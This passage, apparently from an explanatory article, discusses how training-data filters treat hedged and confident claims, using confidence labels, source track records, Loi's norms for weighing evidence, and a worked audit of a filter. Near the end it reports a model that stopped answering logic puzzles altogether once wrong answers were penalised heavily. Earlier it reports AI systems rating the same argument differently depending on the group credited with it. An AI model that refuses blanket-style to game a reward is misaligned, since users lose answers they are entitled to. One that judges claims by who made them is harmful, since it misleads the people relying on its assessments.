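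Storing confidence gives the same 75% in this example because it still accepts the blog's 90% without checking it. But a label can survive a rewrite that deletes the word "may", and it turns the blog's tone into a number someone can later check. Labels take more work to produce. Software has to separate each page into claims, decide which words each hedge covers and convert the hedge into a number, even though readers disagree widely about what hedges mean. It could also count a polite "we suggest" as doubt. A writer can exploit the policy by claiming 99% confidence, since a label alone doesn't penalize errors. Labels also help only if the model uses them, and warning notices did little to stop models from learning plausible false claims in the training experiments described earlier.

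Weighting by track record corrects the 90% assigned to the blog's claim. The blog's past flat claims were true half the time, so the developer lowers that figure to 50%. The journal's hedged claims were true 60% of the time, so its figure stays at 60%. The result is slightly too low because the blog adds no independent evidence and should have no weight, but it is much closer than the other policies' results. The policy also corrects for polite hedging. If a journal's "may" claims are true 85% of the time, they are counted at 85%.

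The blog could respond by padding its record with obvious truths. If it published 80 claims such as "migraines can cause nausea" alongside 20 claims about treatments, half of them true, 90% of its claims would be true and its flat style would look perfectly calibrated. A developer can make padding harder by keeping separate records for each topic, or by giving more credit for claims that other sources got wrong. Either remedy leaves fewer claims on which to judge each source.

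Labels and track records work best together. To judge whether a source's confidence is justified, a developer needs a record of how confident the source said it was. That record also gives the source a reason to state its confidence honestly.

### Norms for weighing sources

A source's track record should also count only as evidence of its reliability. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) proposes written norms for how AI systems weigh evidence and sources. In one experiment behind the proposal, AI systems rated the same arguments attributed to different sources. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK and 0.64 when attributed to the College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were 0.74 and 0.72, respectively. A fixed preference for one group can't explain this, because the gap depended on the argument.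 Some of the written evaluations suggest that the systems lowered an argument's score when it didn't fit the group's known views.

Loi recommends separating what a system can inspect from what it has to take on trust, and letting information about the source affect only the second. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing its author, but can't check from a trial report whether the researchers recorded the results honestly. For the migraine trial, the journal's record would count when judging whether the data are sound, but not when checking whether the conclusion follows from them.

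Loi's eight principles include calibration, which rules out both overstating certainty and hedging more than the uncertainty warrants. Loi argues that people could reasonably reject a policy that allows systems to mislead them by overclaiming, or to give them only hedges when they need usable guidance. Under other principles, systems should show where their claims come from and keep their judgments stable when only the framing of a claim changes. Expectations about a source should rest on its record and public commitments, not on stereotypes.

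These norms would rule out a filter that deletes every "may", but they don't set a score for any sentence. Loi doesn't specify how to build them into a system and says they still need to be turned into standards an auditor could apply.

### An audit for any filter

A developer can test a filter for a hedging penalty without knowing how the filter works. The test needs documents whose main claims are now known to be true or false, such as small trials that larger ones later confirmed or contradicted, or forecasts whose deadlines have passed. It measures separately whether the filter scores hedged text lower and whether filtering makes the evidence pool more overconfident, because either can happen without the other.

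The first part is the paired test described earlier. The filter scores matched hedged and unhedged versions of each document, and the developer counts how many documents pass in only one version.

The ideal count isn't always zero, because a filter may reasonably score the flat version of a well-supported claim higher. The developer should therefore report the count separately for strongly and weakly supported claims. If the filter scores the flat version higher equally often in both groups, it is rewarding tone.

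In the second part, the filter sorts the original documents. People rate how confident each claim sounds without being told whether it is true. The developer then calculates the overconfidence gap separately for kept and rejected claims. As in the earlier formula for dropping hedged claims, the filter changes the pool's gap by the difference between these two gaps times the share of claims it rejects.

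Suppose the filter keeps 700 of 1,000 claims. The kept claims sound 88% sure on average and 78% are true, a gap of 10 points. The rejected claims sound 70% sure on average and 65% are true, a gap of 5 points. The gap across all 1,000 claims was 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 points, so the filter raised it by 1.5 points. It also raised accuracy from about 74% to 78%.

If the matched versions receive equal scores but the kept claims have a larger gap, the hedges aren't the cause. The filter might favor a topic or genre in which writers overclaim. If the filter penalizes the hedged versions but the two gaps are equal, the penalty may still be unfair to careful writers, but it hasn't made the pool more overconfident on these questions.

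The audit requires many claims. With 1,000, the 5-point difference in the example would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the developer couldn't be sure it was real. With 4,000, the margin would be about 3 points. It would be wider if many claims came from the same documents or if raters disagreed about how confident the claims sounded.

Questions with known answers also tend to be older, so a filter built on a language model may already have learned the answers. It could then reject false claims that it would have accepted when they were new. Claims settled after the model's training ended avoid this problem, but there are fewer of them.

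### Scarce records and empty hedges

The lack of outcomes is an even greater problem for judging individual sources. An audit can pool claims from thousands of pages, but a source's track record can include only its own claims. If 14 of a website's 20 checked claims were true, its accuracy is 70%, with a margin of about 20 points either way. That is too imprecise to distinguish a careful site from a careless one. Many sites have no checked claims, and a claim about a drug's effects over 30 years may take that long to check.

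A developer can set a new source's estimated accuracy to the average for similar sources, then adjust it as the source's claims are checked. For example, a new health site might start as if 12 of 20 claims had proved true. If its first 10 checked claims all proved true, its estimated accuracy would rise from 60% to 73%. This prevents a short run of luck from counting too much, but it also means a good new source's score rises slowly, and the choice of "similar sources" can bring back the stereotypes that Loi warns about.

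Critics of rewarding doubt worry instead that writers and models will add meaningless hedges. Training has already produced extreme cases besides the image captions described earlier. When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer to 20 points on a set of logic puzzles, their model stopped answering altogether. Human writers may also have reasons to fake modesty. Loi cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice to admit a weakness before making a case, because audiences take the admission as a sign of honesty.

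The squared-error reward addresses this objection where outcomes are available, because it rewards accurate confidence rather than hedging. A source that is 90% likely to be right scores 0.81 on average if it says so, and 0.65 if it hedges down to 50%. It would lose the same 0.16 by claiming certainty about something only 60% likely, so empty hedges and overclaiming lower the score equally when the stated confidence is equally far from the actual probability.

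This protection disappears when nobody knows whether the claims turned out to be true. Rewarding hedges then raises a text's score for using the word "may", and penalizing them lowers it, whether or not the writer has any doubt. On topics where nobody has checked enough claims, ignoring hedges at least gives writers no reason to add or remove them.
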